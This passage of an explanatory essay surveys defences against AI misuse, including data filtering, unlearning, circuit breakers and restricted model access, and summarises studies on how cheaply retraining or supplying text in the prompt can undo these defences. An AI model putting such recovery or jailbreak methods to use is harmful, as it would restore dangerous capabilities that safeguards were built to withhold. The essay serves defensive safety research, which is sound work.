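Limits on tools also help when a jailbreak's harm depends on what an agent does. If a user persuades an agent to attack another company's computers, a sandbox without internet access still blocks the attack. The sandbox does not stop the agent from giving a harmful answer that the user can use herself.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

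Developers can also try to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge to give a dangerous answer. A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. Pretraining data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from that collection. Unlearning instead tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to remove facts related to biological weapons. They used questions that experts had chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. About 92% of all documents passed, and a small classifier could review the rest. Together these steps used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers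 skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, keeping each to 6.9 billion parameters so that they could train and compare several. When the filtered models had to judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the weapons-related questions. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer without reading the question, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

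Filtering the training data works the same way for every prompt, so it passes the second and third questions of the test for class elimination. The developer chooses the training text before anyone uses the model, and no new wording can make a model recall a document that was not in its training data. Whether filtering passes the first question depends on the behaviour. "The model never trained on a document with two listed terms" is an exact rule, but it does not guarantee the vaguer rule that "the model cannot help anyone make a weapon". The database account that could not delete tables had a similar limit.

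Filtering also removes knowledge that honest people could use. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce this loss by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After word-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After whole documents were removed, it did as well as one trained with about one thirtieth. Word-level filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but had no measurable effect on other subjects.

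Rathi and Radford also checked whether a model that knows little about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with word-level filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents filtered out also refused many harmless questions.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

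Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further. The developer's classifiers offer no protection there, because users can leave them out. Protection then depends on how much extra training the model needs to regain the missing knowledge.

Unlearning does poorly on this measure. One leading method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve the rest. In Rathi and Radford's test, undoing RMU took 13 times less text than undoing word-level filtering, but only 1.5 times less than undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, while filtering stops much of it from forming.

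O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of weapons-related scientific text. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with circuit breakers, which developers add after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to quickly make the circuit breakers ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' weapons-related scores.

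That resistance may still be cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50 and that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for under $100. The $50 figure doesn't show that full recovery is that cheap, because O'Brien and colleagues say their models substantially resisted the attack it describes. The attacker would also need a good dataset and some skill. But a determined group could afford a run a hundred times as long.

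Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery directly in protein models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. Larger models lost more and cost more to restore, but restoring the largest, with 3 billion parameters, still took about $47 to $79 of computing time. The result may not apply exactly to chatbots, but companies do release open biology models with this safeguard.

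Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by actively working against the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are their results for a model with about a billion parameters:

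| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone, with little loss on general text. The advantage grew with model size. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain such a model.

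These figures cannot be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predicted the text of medical papers. A model may get better at prediction by picking up their style and vocabulary before it knows many facts. The two studies also used different subjects and model sizes.

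The risk from retraining is smaller when a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, because it can control or refuse further training. Filtering might therefore protect a closed model against jailbreaks better than it protects an open model against retraining by whoever has its parameters. AI companies say they filter dangerous material from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

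### What users can supply themselves

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself.

Circuit breakers helped even when the answer was in the prompt, because they interfered with the model's use of weapons-related text. Combining them with filtering gave the best results across the attacks tested. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

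O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can usually find it without the model. This limits the harm that search adds, though a novice may still benefit from a model that explains a difficult paper and connects it with others. Filtering helps most where the dangerous facts are few, specialised and hard to find. It seems less promising for cyber-attacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same general knowledge that programmers use every day.

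The largest language models in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The evidence that filtering works better in larger models is encouraging, but a more capable model may also be better at working out a missing fact from what it knows.

### Withholding the capability

A company can also train a highly capable model and restrict who may use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. An access check passes the test for class elimination because its rule is exact and it doesn't read the prompt, so someone without access cannot gain it by rewording a request. The protection still depends on careful vetting and on partners keeping their accounts secure.

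Claude Fable 5 weakens this separation because it gives anyone access to the same underlying model, with safeguards. A jailbreak that got past all the safeguards could in principle expose the abilities that Anthropic reserves for its partners.

Fable 5's fallback passes blocked requests to a weaker model. For biology, Anthropic now uses Claude Opus 5, which it says is less capable in that field. No prompt can draw out knowledge or skill that the weaker model lacks, so this part of the defence does not depend on recognising an attack. But a classifier still decides which model answers, and if it misses a harmful request, Fable 5 answers it.

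The fallback mainly makes false positives less harmful. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets help, so Anthropic can set the classifier more strictly. How much she loses depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, the first fallback model, which suggests a noticeable loss on difficult work. OpenAI's retry option for GPT-5.6 Sol involves the same compromise.

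Restricting access also gives the company power over who benefits. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with advanced AI development. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that if the aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have access. His complaint concerned research, but a company also decides who benefits when it lets some security firms use its strongest model and excludes their competitors.

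Withholding a model also protects less as other developers catch up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that holds, defenders get some months to repair their systems before attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Mythos 5's partners are using the model to find software flaws, so the delay could be valuable.

Filtering and restricted access can also work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Ordinary software would check the user's account, so no classifier would need to judge the request. Another approach, gradient routing, trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a small group of its parameters. The company can then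 delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for vetted researchers. An approved toxicologist could ask her question in plain words, while public users would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.
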